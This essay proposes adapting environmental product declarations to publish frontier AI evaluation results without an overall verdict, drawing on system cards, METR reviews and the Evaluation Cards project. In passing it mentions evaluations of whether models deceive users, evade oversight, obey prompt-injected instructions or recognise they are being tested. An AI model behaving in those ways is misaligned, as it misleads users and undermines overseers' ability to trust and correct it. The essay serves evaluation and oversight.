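# Environmental product declarations as a model for disclosing AI evaluation results without an overall score

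## What an environmental product declaration is, and how AI evaluation results are published now

An environmental product declaration (EPD) is a verified document that gives figures on a product's environmental impacts, from raw material to disposal, in a fixed format. Manufacturers publish EPDs mainly for other businesses, such as a building firm choosing between two makes of window. An EPD contains no grade or verdict, so the buyer has to work out from the figures which window is better.

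AI developers also publish figures about their products, but in a much looser form. On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released its most capable public model with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long report on how the company had tested it. Anthropic published a similar report. A hospital choosing between frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day), or an official advising on their use, therefore has plenty to read, but can't compare the reports directly because each developer chose its own tests and drew its own conclusions. Would a common sheet of figures without a verdict serve these readers better? What would they lose by not having an overall score?

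The figures in question are test results, on what a model can do and how it behaves; AI's carbon footprint is a separate subject.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply the EPD standard to AI evaluation results. The standard is ISO 14025, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and its current edition is *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026). It could not be applied to AI evaluations as written, because ISO limits it to the environmental side of products and admits social and economic matters only as additional information. AI evaluation reports could still adopt its form, with common rules for each kind of figure, a check by someone other than the person who produced it, and no judgement on whether the product is good.

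### The vocabulary of an EPD

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for adding up a product's resource use, emissions and resulting impacts over its whole life. For a window, this includes melting sand into glass, producing the aluminium or timber for the frame, transporting the window to the building site and disposing of it at the end of its life.

These amounts are hard to compare unless they refer to the same thing, since a big window takes more glass than a small one. All the figures therefore refer to a functional unit, which is a quantified service. For windows, it might be 1 square metre of window with a stated insulation value for 25 years. If a window lasts only half that time, the assessor has to count two of them.

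Even then, two honest manufacturers could get different results for identical windows if only one of them counted the lorry. Product category rules (PCR) are meant to prevent this by fixing how everyone calculates and reports results within a category, a group of products that can do the same job. For windows, they would specify whether to count the lorry and what lifetime to assume. The 2006 edition of ISO 14025, which the Bahamas standards bureau (BBSQ) reprinted as a draft national standard, *Environmental labels and declarations*, requires a panel of outsiders to review these rules. It also lists a difference in PCR as one reason two declarations may have only limited comparability.

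The programme operator issues the programme's rules and publishes the declarations. It can be a trade association, such as one for window makers, a public agency, a scientific institute or a company, provided that it "acts objectively", in the words of the 2026 edition. One established programme is the International EPD System, which lets anyone download declarations from its library for free.

An indicator is a single reported figure, such as the window's climate impact in kilograms of CO2-equivalent, a unit that expresses each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. An EPD reports several indicators without combining them into an overall score. ISO requires the programme to determine the indicators in advance, so a manufacturer cannot omit water use just because its figure is embarrassing.

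ISO requires independent verification of both the LCA data and the finished EPD, but the verifier may work within the manufacturer's organisation. The 2026 edition requires a third-party verifier only for EPDs addressed to consumers. Readers also see less than the verifier does. According to the International EPD System's *Environmental Product Declaration*, the full LCA report stays confidential, and the public document contains only the verified results and other relevant information in the standard format.

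### Labels, claims and declarations

EPDs are one of several kinds of environmental statement, and for many years ISO sorted the main kinds into three numbered types.

A Type I statement was an ecolabel. An outside body sets criteria for a product such as washing-up liquid, checks the products that manufacturers submit and awards its logo to those that pass. A shopper who sees the logo can tell that the liquid met the criteria without knowing what they were. Type II covered self-declared claims, such as "80% recycled plastic" on the bottle, where the manufacturer chooses what to mention and vouches for it. The EPD was Type III, which provided quantified data under common rules and had no pass mark.

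The type numbers are now obsolete. In June 2026 ISO published the second edition of ISO 14025, replacing the 2006 edition, and removed the three types from it and from its sister standards on ecolabels and self-declared claims. ISO now advises against terms including the EPD's old name, "Type III environmental declaration". EPD International's *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026), from the company behind the International EPD System, describes the revision as the most significant in nearly 20 years, though the company helped draft it and is not a disinterested judge. Other changes it lists include requirements for the software tools that generate EPDs and stricter treatment of conflicts of interest. The International EPD System still describes its own EPDs as Type III declarations, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still writes of "Type I environmental labeling". This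 report uses "EPD" for declarations under either edition.

The revision kept the rule that matters most for AI. Paragraph 0.3 of the new introduction states that an EPD is "not in itself a comparative assertion" and that it "does not declare the environmental preferability of a product". A comparative assertion is a public claim that one product is better than, or equal to, a competing product with the same function. The 2006 edition, as reprinted by BBSQ, has the same rule in the sentence that names informed comparison between products as a purpose of the declarations.

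An EPD is meant to help buyers compare products, but it deliberately leaves the comparison to them. Suppose one window has a climate impact of 60 kilograms per functional unit and its competitor 75, while the competitor needs less water. Both EPDs can be correct. Which window is preferable depends on how much the buyer cares about water, and neither the manufacturer nor the verifier has any special authority on that.

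### What developers publish about their models

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed task set and scoring method. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. This score, a single figure from a single test, is the AI counterpart of an indicator in an environmental product declaration.

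An evaluation result depends on both the model and the harness used to test it. The harness is the software and settings of the evaluation, including the prompts, the tools the model may use and the code that scores the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when tested in the company's own chat application, where safety instructions precede every conversation, than it did without those instructions. A system card is a report that contains a model's evaluation results and the developer's own conclusions from them.

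This card is typical of its kind. It covers one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. In more than 200 pages, Anthropic reports evaluations in seven areas. The card starts with catastrophic risks under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. It then covers cybersecurity, the model's response to harmful requests, and its safety when it acts as an agent, operating a computer or writing code by itself. A long chapter on alignment examines whether the model deceives users, ignores restrictions or evades oversight. The next section, on model welfare, reports interviews with the model about its own circumstances. The card also reports more than thirty tests of capability, from software engineering to organic chemistry.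 Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It generally copied the figures for competitors' models from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards.

Anthropic publishes its conclusions along with the figures, in a summary at the front. It judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached a level it calls CB-1, at which a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not CB-2, at which a model could stand in for rare experts. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It classes one result, on political influence campaigns, as inconclusive because the test seems to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people.

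The results also do not all favor the same model. Compared with recent Claude models, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often and was less honest under pressure. But it was also Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. As with the two windows, whether it is safer overall depends on how much weight each result is given. In other cases, the weights do not matter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones, so it is better on these two measures combined, however they are weighted.

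OpenAI organises its cards differently, assessing GPT-6.2 for severe risks under its own "tracked categories" (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), with separate sets of tests for a "High" and a "Critical" level. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that the company placed both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra at High for self-improvement. There is no obvious way to convert OpenAI's High into Anthropic's CB-1 or CB-2. Some tests appear in both companies' cards, but tests with the same name may not measure the same thing. Anthropic uses ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, to measure its model's capability. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ExploitGym problems also appear in the alignment chapter, where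 they are used to test whether the model resists a planted temptation.

Outsiders make limited contributions to the cards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026), which suggests how many figures a developer holds on a single model. METR also had ten business days of access to run a small number of tests itself, but it relied primarily on the company's information and on background knowledge of earlier models. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The arrangement was the same for Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one test and what Anthropic had told it. This is much better than no outside review, but it falls short of having a verifier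 check each figure on the sheet against its data.

In ISO's old scheme, a system card would be closest to a Type II self-declared claim. Beyond what disclosure laws require, the developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and how to interpret the results. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which reports regressions that no company would print on a product label. But if a test is missing from a card, a reader cannot tell whether the developer never ran it or left out a result it disliked. An EPD removes that doubt because its list of indicators is set in advance.

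The way companies draw conclusions from their figures has also been criticized. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card and called its risk assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". He says the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions turn out well. He agrees with the decision on biological weapons, though he asks what higher number would have changed it. He rejects the decision on automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times. He could assess these decisions individually only because he had figures to read as well as the company's conclusions.

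One might conclude that developers should publish the figures in a common format and leave the verdicts to readers, as in an EPD. Others would want somebody to weight and combine the figures into an overall score or grade, arguing that few readers can digest 212 benchmarks. A third view is that the public needs a judgement of whether the model is safe enough to release or use, based on limits that someone has set and has to defend. The choice between these positions depends on four questions. Can anyone compare results that come from different developers and different harnesses? Can anyone justify one weighting of the results over another? How do readers use figures, and how do they use grades? Can outsiders check the figures, which may stop being true when the developer updates the model?

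## The case for publishing figures without a verdict

The simplest of the three positions is that AI developers should publish their test results in a common format and leave the verdict to the reader. Its supporters can point to the EPD, which has taken this form for at least two decades. Even a sheet of bare figures takes a lot of preparation, and much of the case for the position rests on that work.

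### Making an EPD

Before a company can declare its glass wool for roofs in an EPD, the programme operator has to define which products belong in the same category. In the 2006 edition of ISO 14025, which BBSQ reprinted, products count as similar if the same functional unit fits all of them. Glass wool and foam boards are made of different materials, but they can share a category because both can insulate a square metre of roof to a stated value for 50 years. Roof paint can't be in that category because the unit doesn't fit it.

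The category then needs rules, and EPD International's *General Programme Instructions for the International EPD System* (2025) sets out how to write them. EPD International considers these instructions closely aligned with the 2026 edition of the standard. A moderator gathers a committee, which drafts the rules based on existing life cycle assessments. The draft goes online for at least eight weeks so that anyone with an interest, including competitors, can comment. The committee must give a reason for rejecting a comment. A review panel then examines the draft, and its chair must be independent of the industries that make or supply the products. If the panel can't agree, it votes and records the dissent. EPD International's secretariat can veto the result only in exceptional cases where the programme's future may be at risk. The finished rules are valid for three to five years.

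EPD International's *Construction Products* (2025) is a rule book of this kind. The 83-page document is valid until April 2030. Its committee included a Swedish environmental research institute, a concrete association from New Zealand and several companies. Much of the book sets rules for small details that could otherwise change a result, such as how to treat the factory's machinery or the electricity it buys. The old version normally stays valid for at least 180 days after a major new one appears, which gives manufacturers time to adapt.

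The committee also chooses the indicators. It starts from a default list and may depart from it for good reason, for example if earlier assessments or environmental groups have identified a problem that the list misses. This choice is a judgement about what matters, made before anyone has measured the glass wool.

The manufacturer, or a consultant it hires, then carries out the life cycle assessment. It collects data on materials, energy, transport and waste, calculates the indicators according to the rules and enters the results in the standard format. Once an independent verifier has approved the data and the declaration, the manufacturer registers the EPD and pays a fee, and the operator publishes it. The EPD is normally valid for five years, but the manufacturer must update it sooner if, for instance, a production change makes any indicator at least 10% worse.

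EPD International requires that an EPD "not include rating, judgements, or direct comparisons with other products or companies", which also rules out weighted results. A manufacturer may not compare the product with its own earlier version or hint that it leads the market. Pictures are also suspect, because a photograph of a forest can work as an environmental claim. The results tables may contain no blank cells, and a manufacturer may enter zero only for a value it has calculated to be zero.

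### Reading a real declaration

Albomay, a Slovenian foundry that melts aluminium scrap into ingots, published an EPD through the International EPD System in January 2024. Other companies use such ingots to make products like car parts and electronic enclosures. The table's left column lists what clause 7.2 of the 2006 edition requires in every declaration, and the right column shows how Albomay met each requirement.

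| Required in every EPD | Albomay's declaration |
|---|---|
| The organisation making the declaration | Albomay d.o.o., Jesenice, Slovenia |
| Description of the product | Aluminium ingots from recycling |
| Product identification, such as a model number | Five casting alloys, each with its European alloy number |
| Programme and programme operator | International EPD System, EPD International AB in Stockholm |
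| The product category rules used | "Basic Aluminum products and special alloys", version 1 |
| Publication date and period of validity | 31 January 2024 to 31 January 2029 |
| Data from the life cycle assessment | Impacts, resource use and waste per kilogram of ingot |
| Additional environmental information, where relevant | An environmental management certificate, and the climate impact of the best of the five alloys |
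| Materials and substances in the product | 95% recycled aluminium, 2% from the foundry's own waste, 3% alloying elements |
| Life cycle stages left out | Use and disposal of the ingot, and production of the scrap |
| Warning that EPDs from different programmes may not be comparable | Included, with the conditions for a fair comparison |
| Where to find explanatory material | The programme's website |

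ISO also requires the name of the person who chaired the review of the category rules and a statement on whether verification was internal or external. Albomay's verifier was external, from the certification company Bureau Veritas.

All of Albomay's figures refer to 1 kilogram of ingot rather than to a service the metal performs, because the foundry doesn't know whether an ingot will end up in a gearbox or a laptop. The climate impact is 0.98 kilograms of CO2-equivalent. Making the kilogram of ingot takes 4.1 litres of fresh water and 13.2 megajoules of non-renewable energy, and leaves 104 grams of non-hazardous waste and 0.45 grams of radioactive waste. Emissions that acidify soil and water come to 0.00175 moles of hydrogen-ion equivalent.

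Albomay also reports that natural gas, which the foundry burns for heat, accounts for 52% of the climate impact. Producing silicon accounts for another 32%, although all the alloying elements together make up only about 3% of the ingot's weight. This breakdown matters because one declaration covers five alloys, and the headline figures are for the worst of them. The best one contains only 0.3% alloying elements and has a climate impact of 0.67 kilograms. Almost all of the difference comes from producing the raw materials, so silicon is very probably the reason.

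A buyer that casts car parts from 100 tonnes of the worst alloy can enter about 98 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in its own life cycle assessment. It can compare the ingots with a competitor's if the competitor's EPD follows the same category rules and the alloy does the same job. It can also see that Albomay would reduce its climate impact far more by replacing its gas than by buying cleaner electricity, because grid electricity accounts for only 8% of that impact.

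The buyer can't tell from the declaration whether 0.98 kilograms is good. There is no industry average to compare it with, and according to a note under the results, the figures do not indicate safety margins, risks or whether thresholds have been exceeded. The buyer also can't work out the impact of the finished car part, because the calculation stops at the foundry gate.

The low figure also reflects assumptions in the calculation, not just the saving from recycling. The calculation excludes the emissions that went into producing the scrap, and where Albomay had no data on how its suppliers sorted the scrap, it assumed that sorting had no impact. A buyer who knows life cycle assessment will look out for such assumptions. The radioactive waste may alarm a buyer who doesn't, though it presumably comes from nuclear power in the electricity supply. The declaration doesn't indicate whether 0.45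 grams is a lot.

The declaration also contains an error. Albomay puts the packaging at 392 milligrams per kilogram of ingot, but the foil, tape and clips it lists add up to only 122, and the weight given for the tape is less than that of a single blood cell. The packaging is far too light to affect the results, but an accredited certification body missed the error. The declaration also includes some self-praise, saying that the product "distinguishes itself" by its high recycled content. Albomay was following an earlier version of the programme's instructions, and a strict verifier might strike out the phrase under the current ban on comparisons.

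### Why stop at the figures?

ISO expects that buyers who can use EPDs to compare products will ask for the better ones, and that manufacturers will improve their products to keep those buyers. This doesn't yet explain why nobody should add a grade, which would make comparison much easier.

The usual argument for leaving out a verdict is that buyers want different things, as with the two windows, where the choice depended on how much the buyer cared about water. AI models have even more varied uses. A hospital that lets a model read incoming letters needs it to resist prompt injection, because any letter could contain hidden instructions. A student who wants a candid opinion on an essay faces little risk from prompt injection but needs a model that stays honest under pressure. Claude Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model against prompt injection but a step back in honesty under pressure,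 so no single grade for it could serve both the hospital and the student.

Supporters also hold that measuring results and judging them are separate jobs for separate people. The engineer who meters the gas at Albomay's furnaces is an expert only in measuring. EPD programmes therefore keep the two jobs in separate documents. A manufacturer may still use its EPD in advertising, but EPD International's *What considerations must be made when making claims based on EPDs* recommends that it follow ISO 14021, the standard for self-declared claims, and avoid vague phrases such as "environmentally friendly". The AI equivalent would be for Anthropic to publish how often its model evaded oversight in tests, and for someone else to decide whether the risk is "low".

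This separation is incomplete, because the committee that picks the indicators decides what is worth measuring. EPD International allows it to use weighted results in making that choice, though it bars them from the EPD itself. If the committee leaves out an impact, every reader effectively gives it a weight of zero. Supporters can fairly answer that the committee decides once for the whole category, after a public consultation, and that no manufacturer decides for its own product. That is an advantage over system cards, where the developer picks the tests, but the claim to neutrality still depends on the committee's choices.

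A more practical argument is that companies might be more willing to publish figures if no outsider were going to grade them. The International EPD System seems to address companies' worries about publishing when it tells manufacturers that an EPD does not imply superiority over other products and that the public document reveals no proprietary processes or details about suppliers. The argument sounds plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. The programme attributes the rapid growth in demand for EPDs partly to new regulations that require verifiable data. If so, many manufacturers publish because they have to, and might do so even if the figures were graded.

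The last argument is that other people can reuse figures, which they can rarely do with grades. The 2006 edition gives the example of a refillable glass bottle. One manufacturer has data on the glass, another on the aluminium cap and a third on the paper label. The bottler can combine these figures, as it could not combine letter grades, into an EPD for the whole bottle. To do so, it must add the missing transport and count how many caps and labels a bottle uses over its life.

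Software can also read many EPDs directly, so an architect can load the figures for every beam and window into a model of a building. A manufacturer can publish one indicator separately as a climate declaration. EPD International permits this only if a full EPD exists and the declaration includes a warning that other environmental issues may be equally or more important.

AI failure rates can't be added up the way kilograms of CO2 can. If a company combines a model that fails 2% of the time with a filter that misses 10% of failures, the combined failure rate could be higher than 0.2%, because the filter may miss exactly the failures that the model tends to produce. Raw results still have many other uses. A researcher can check whether models are getting more honest from year to year, and a regulator can apply a limit that nobody had thought of when the developer ran the test. For these purposes,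 a figure published with its test settings is much more useful than a grade whose formula may have changed since.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that collects AI evaluation results from many sources and deliberately gives no verdict. It shows each result with whatever background the sources provide. In June 2026 the site held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people working on AI evaluation.

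The designers extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to run or report evaluations, and grouped them into a framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication. The site combines existing sources: a shared repository of test runs, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model compiles from the original papers, and public catalogues of models. The designers did not want to give developers another form, because few had adopted earlier ones.

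Each result on the site has an address with up to five levels. Suppose a reader hears that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The address shows that this result belongs to the MATH family, appears in a composite index by the company Artificial Analysis, and comes from a benchmark called MATH-500. It also shows that the result covers only the "advanced math" split of that benchmark and that the metric is accuracy. So the model got 99.4% on one part of one version of the test, which is a narrower achievement than "0.994 on MATH" suggests. The address partly serves the same purpose as the functional unit in an EPD, because it specifies what the number refers to.

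One of the site's records comes from HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford, and gives GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks together with their mean, 0.634. The site shows the mean next to the suite but marks it as a summary and leaves it out of its own leaderboards and averages.

The site then computes four signals. The reproducibility signal shows whether someone else could rerun the test. For an ordinary test, the site checks for the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum answer length. For a test of an AI agent, it also checks for the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. If anything is missing, the site flags the result and lists the gaps. Passing this check doesn't guarantee an exact rerun, which may also depend on the hardware and the random seed.

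The completeness signal measures how thoroughly a benchmark is documented. It is the average score across 28 fields, such as the benchmark's goals, scoring rules and known limitations. A full field scores 1, a half-filled one 0.5 and an empty one 0. A benchmark with 14 full fields, one half-filled and 13 empty gets 14.5 / 28, or about 52%.

The provenance signal shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, whether anyone else has reported it, and which risks the benchmark relates to. The comparability signal applies when there are several scores for the same model on the same test. The site divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the length of the scale and raises a flag if the result exceeds 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 100, a gap of more than 5 points triggers the flag. The rule does not account for chance. On a test with 50 problems, three lucky answers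 change the score by 6 points, which is enough to trigger the flag.

Visitors can read the same record in two modes. The research mode names the missing settings and might show that two scores differ by 0.07 and that the testers used different temperatures. The summary mode, the default, is for officials and other non-specialists. It describes a missing setting with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and it explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

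The two modes draw on interviews the team held between February and April 2026. The paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in some places and 10 in others. The interviewees included government evaluators, engineers at AI companies, a policy assistant in the European Union and the head of policy at a non-profit. The interviewers asked them what they were trying to decide when they looked at evaluation results, then let them try the tool while thinking aloud. One interviewee said the tool was better than all other ways of reviewing results, and another described the time saved as "huge".

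This interview feedback is encouraging but weak evidence. The team recruited the interviewees through its own contacts, most of them live in North America, and people tend to be polite about a tool when its makers are asking. The interviews also don't clearly favour publishing figures alone. Every policy interviewee said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. The team responded with plain-language context, but a one-word verdict would also have given policymakers a clear takeaway.

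Ghosh and colleagues chose not to assign letter grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness, because they want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. They also don't judge whether a score is adequate for safety, regulation or a particular use, because the criteria for such judgements vary with the jurisdiction and the use case. A 2% error rate may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but far too high for sorting X-rays, and the team cannot know which use a visitor to the site has in mind.

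The cards still involve some judgement. The completeness figure gives all 28 fields the same weight, so omitting a link to a plan registered in advance lowers a benchmark's figure as much as omitting the scoring rules. The figure is therefore an overall score, though for the documentation, not the model. Someone also had to choose the limit in the 5% rule. Ghosh and colleagues admit that their scheme reflects choices about what counts as a complete evaluation, and they let outsiders contest those choices. A major change requires a written proposal, 21 days of public comment and the consent of a steering group. An EPD committee must likewise allow eight weeks for comments on new rules and then submit them to a review panel.

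A bigger difference is that nobody has to fill in an evaluation card. *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition's statement of principles for the site, promises never to estimate a missing score. If a developer published nothing, the cell stays empty to show the gap in the public record, and visitors can draw their own conclusions, since "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information". An EPD's category rules, by contrast, fix which figures are due, and the operator will not publish a declaration without the mandatory ones.

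Ghosh and colleagues found that nearly all public results lacked at least one of the basic settings, and that developers were worse than outsiders at reporting them. These results were public before the paper came out, so they can't show how developers will respond to the cards. But they cast some doubt on the idea that companies will disclose freely as long as nobody grades their documentation, since nobody was grading it then either.

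### Who does the interpreting?

Ghosh and colleagues complain that evaluation results often arrive without context, "leaving critical interpretive work to those least well positioned to perform it". A critic could make the same complaint about their own cards and about EPDs. Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer has complete, honestly reported figures for three models, and learns that the best of them obeyed hidden instructions in 2% of attempts. She has to decide whether that is good enough for a system that reads patients' letters. The people who ran the test know how sophisticated the attacks were and probably have some idea how often such attacks occur in practice. If they don't share their opinion, she and her counterparts in every other hospital have to guess.

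A reader may also mistake the tidy format for a seal of approval. Ghosh and colleagues foresee that developers could present a high completeness figure as proof of a good evaluation, when it only shows that the documentation is thorough. They avoid grades partly to guard against this, but concede that they cannot fully prevent it.

The objection is even stronger where the harm falls on people who aren't buying anything. A hospital could reasonably ignore the figures on biological weapons, since its doctors will never ask for help making them. Everyone else has an interest in those figures but no say in the purchase. The same is true of Albomay's CO2, which warms the planet whether or not the foundry's customers care about it.

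Supporters can reply that they don't expect anyone to read the figures without help. When an EPD addresses consumers, the 2006 edition forbids the manufacturer to omit or simplify any required content, but requires it to supply explanatory material on request, at a reasonable cost. Representatives of consumers and of environmental interests must also take part in developing the declaration or the programme. The summary mode of Evaluation Cards is likewise meant to help readers. Leaving verdicts off the sheet also doesn't stop others from publishing their own. A medical association could advise on which models are fit to read patients' letters, and a patients' group could use the same figures to argue that none are.

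This reply works well when the readers are businesses, as EPD readers mostly are. A large foundry can hire someone who understands units such as moles of hydrogen ions. The reply helps the purchasing officer less, because she can learn from an explanation what the 2% means but not whether to accept it. She needs the medical association or a similar body to make that judgment, and no rule requires anyone to do so. The reply fails for biological weapons, since a developer can still release the model even after everyone has read an expert verdict on it.

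## What a declaration of a frontier model's evaluation results would contain

An AI developer that wanted to publish a sheet like Albomay's would need a counterpart for each part of it. Some parts would need little more than a new name. Others fit AI evaluations badly, often because a model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tries, whereas the weight of a piece of aluminium doesn't depend on who weighs it.

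The equivalent of product category rules would be evaluation rules, which would specify how to run and report one kind of evaluation, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. A committee would have to settle several questions in these rules once, for all developers.

### The task and the effort

In an AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent of a functional unit (such as a square metre of roof insulated for 50 years) is a fixed set of tasks with a stated limit on effort. For example, the unit could be "attempts each of these 500 bugs once, writing at most 200,000 tokens per bug", whereas "fixes software bugs" would be too vague. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads and writes. The unit describes a test rather than a service because the developer, like Albomay, doesn't know what customers will do with the product.

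The rules would have to specify the tasks exactly because, as with MATH, one name can cover several tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 scored 59% on it, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick all the right answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suspect that the easier version had reached its ceiling. An official who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the two models were equally good at virology.

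The effort budget is harder to set. Models usually do better when they can write more or try again, so the rules have to cap something, such as time or spending, and the choice of cap can favour some models over others. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.2, or $80 in a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. The fast mode can therefore write up to 2.5 times as much under a one-hour cap, but only half as much under a $100 cap. Window makers don't have this problem because a square metre is the same size whatever the window costs.

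The right cap also depends on who might use the model. The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is an international group of government bodies that test AI. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, distinguishes between a user who asks once and someone who asks for a forbidden answer in hundreds of different ways. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The rules might therefore require the same figure at two budgets, one for an ordinary user and one for an attacker.

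### What counts as the product

An EPD's system boundary defines which life-cycle stages its figures cover. In a declaration for an AI model, the boundary would define what the tester ran with the model: tools such as web search, filters that block dangerous requests, and instructions that the developer adds to every conversation.

As with version 5.1, Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2. A test of how much the model helps with biological weapons could give a high figure for Mythos and a low one for Fable, and both would be correct.

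The boundary can also shift within a single system card. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to see how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Both choices make sense because a safeguard or a refusal could hide what the model can do. But a reader who compares these figures with results from the finished product is comparing different systems.

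The rules could require two columns of results, one with safeguards and one without. The hospital needs the column with safeguards because that is how it will use the model. A regulator also needs the other column, in case someone finds a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards). This would roughly double the testing, and the rules would still need to define "without safeguards", because a model's training makes it refuse some requests even when no filter is running.

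### Trials and margins of error

Data quality in an EPD depends largely on where the numbers come from, for instance whether a foundry metered its gas or used an industry average. In an AI declaration, it would depend more on how many tasks the tester set, how often the model attempted each one and how far chance could have moved the result. This part carries over easily because statisticians have standard methods for it.

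The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. A second model that gets 87 right may not be any better. The network wants almost all evaluations to include such intervals.

Reporting the margin of error is especially important for small tests. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. A score of 50% on such a test has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

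A margin of this kind covers only random variation between trials. Many testers use a second language model to grade the answers, and if it misclassifies polite evasions as refusals, it will do so in every trial, so running more trials won't correct the error. The AAIMES Network recommends that people check a sample of the grades and that the tester disclose how many they checked. An AI declaration would need a line for that number.

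### Which figures the developer must give

The fixed list of indicators may be the most valuable feature of an EPD but also one of the hardest to copy. A kilogram of CO2 means the same in every edition of the rules, but AI tests become less informative over time. Models reach the top of the scale, or the questions end up in the training data and a high score shows only that the model has seen the answers before. The AAIMES Network advises against publishing whole test sets for this reason. A committee could fix what to measure and replace the questions every few months, but then nobody could tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from the new questions.

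The rules would also have to deal with blank cells, which are not allowed in an EPD. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for the results of general-purpose models. (It is separate from the Evaluation Cards website.) Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents and wrote "N.A" where they couldn't find information. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric for any of them, and they found no safety scores. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had published one safety score, 80.6, an average over six datasets. Dhar and colleagues could not tell from it how the model did on toxicity, bias or any other particular risk.

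EvalCards would not force developers to fill the gaps. Dhar and colleagues want reports to be easy to write and don't want to require tests that need too much computing power. That concern is reasonable for a university group with a small model, but much weaker for a company that already has scores on 212 benchmarks. A committee could limit the compulsory list to frontier models.

A comparison figure, which Albomay's declaration lacked, would help readers more than almost anything else on the sheet. For many AI tests, this figure can be the score of human experts. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat them on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons makes the model look better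 than it should, because the humans had taken a harder version of the virology test. Still, "about as good as an expert" is far more informative than "somewhat better than the last Gemini". A committee could allow this comparison and still ban comparisons between products, because a human expert isn't a product.

Facts that affect how far a reader should trust the figures would go in the section that an EPD sets aside for additional information. One such fact could be whether the model recognised that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

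### The verifier's statement and the expiry date

An EPD names its verifier. An AI declaration should also state what the verifier had access to and who paid. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 is a good example. It opens with a note that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text. METR also limits its findings to AI research ability, so readers can see that it isn't vouching for the rest of the system card.

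Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about making a pathogen or prompts that defeat a safeguard. EPD programmes protect commercial secrets by showing the full life cycle assessment only to the verifier. The AAIMES Network similarly recommends varying the detail by audience, with one level for the public, another for trusted bodies such as government institutes and a third for the developer, who has to fix any problems.

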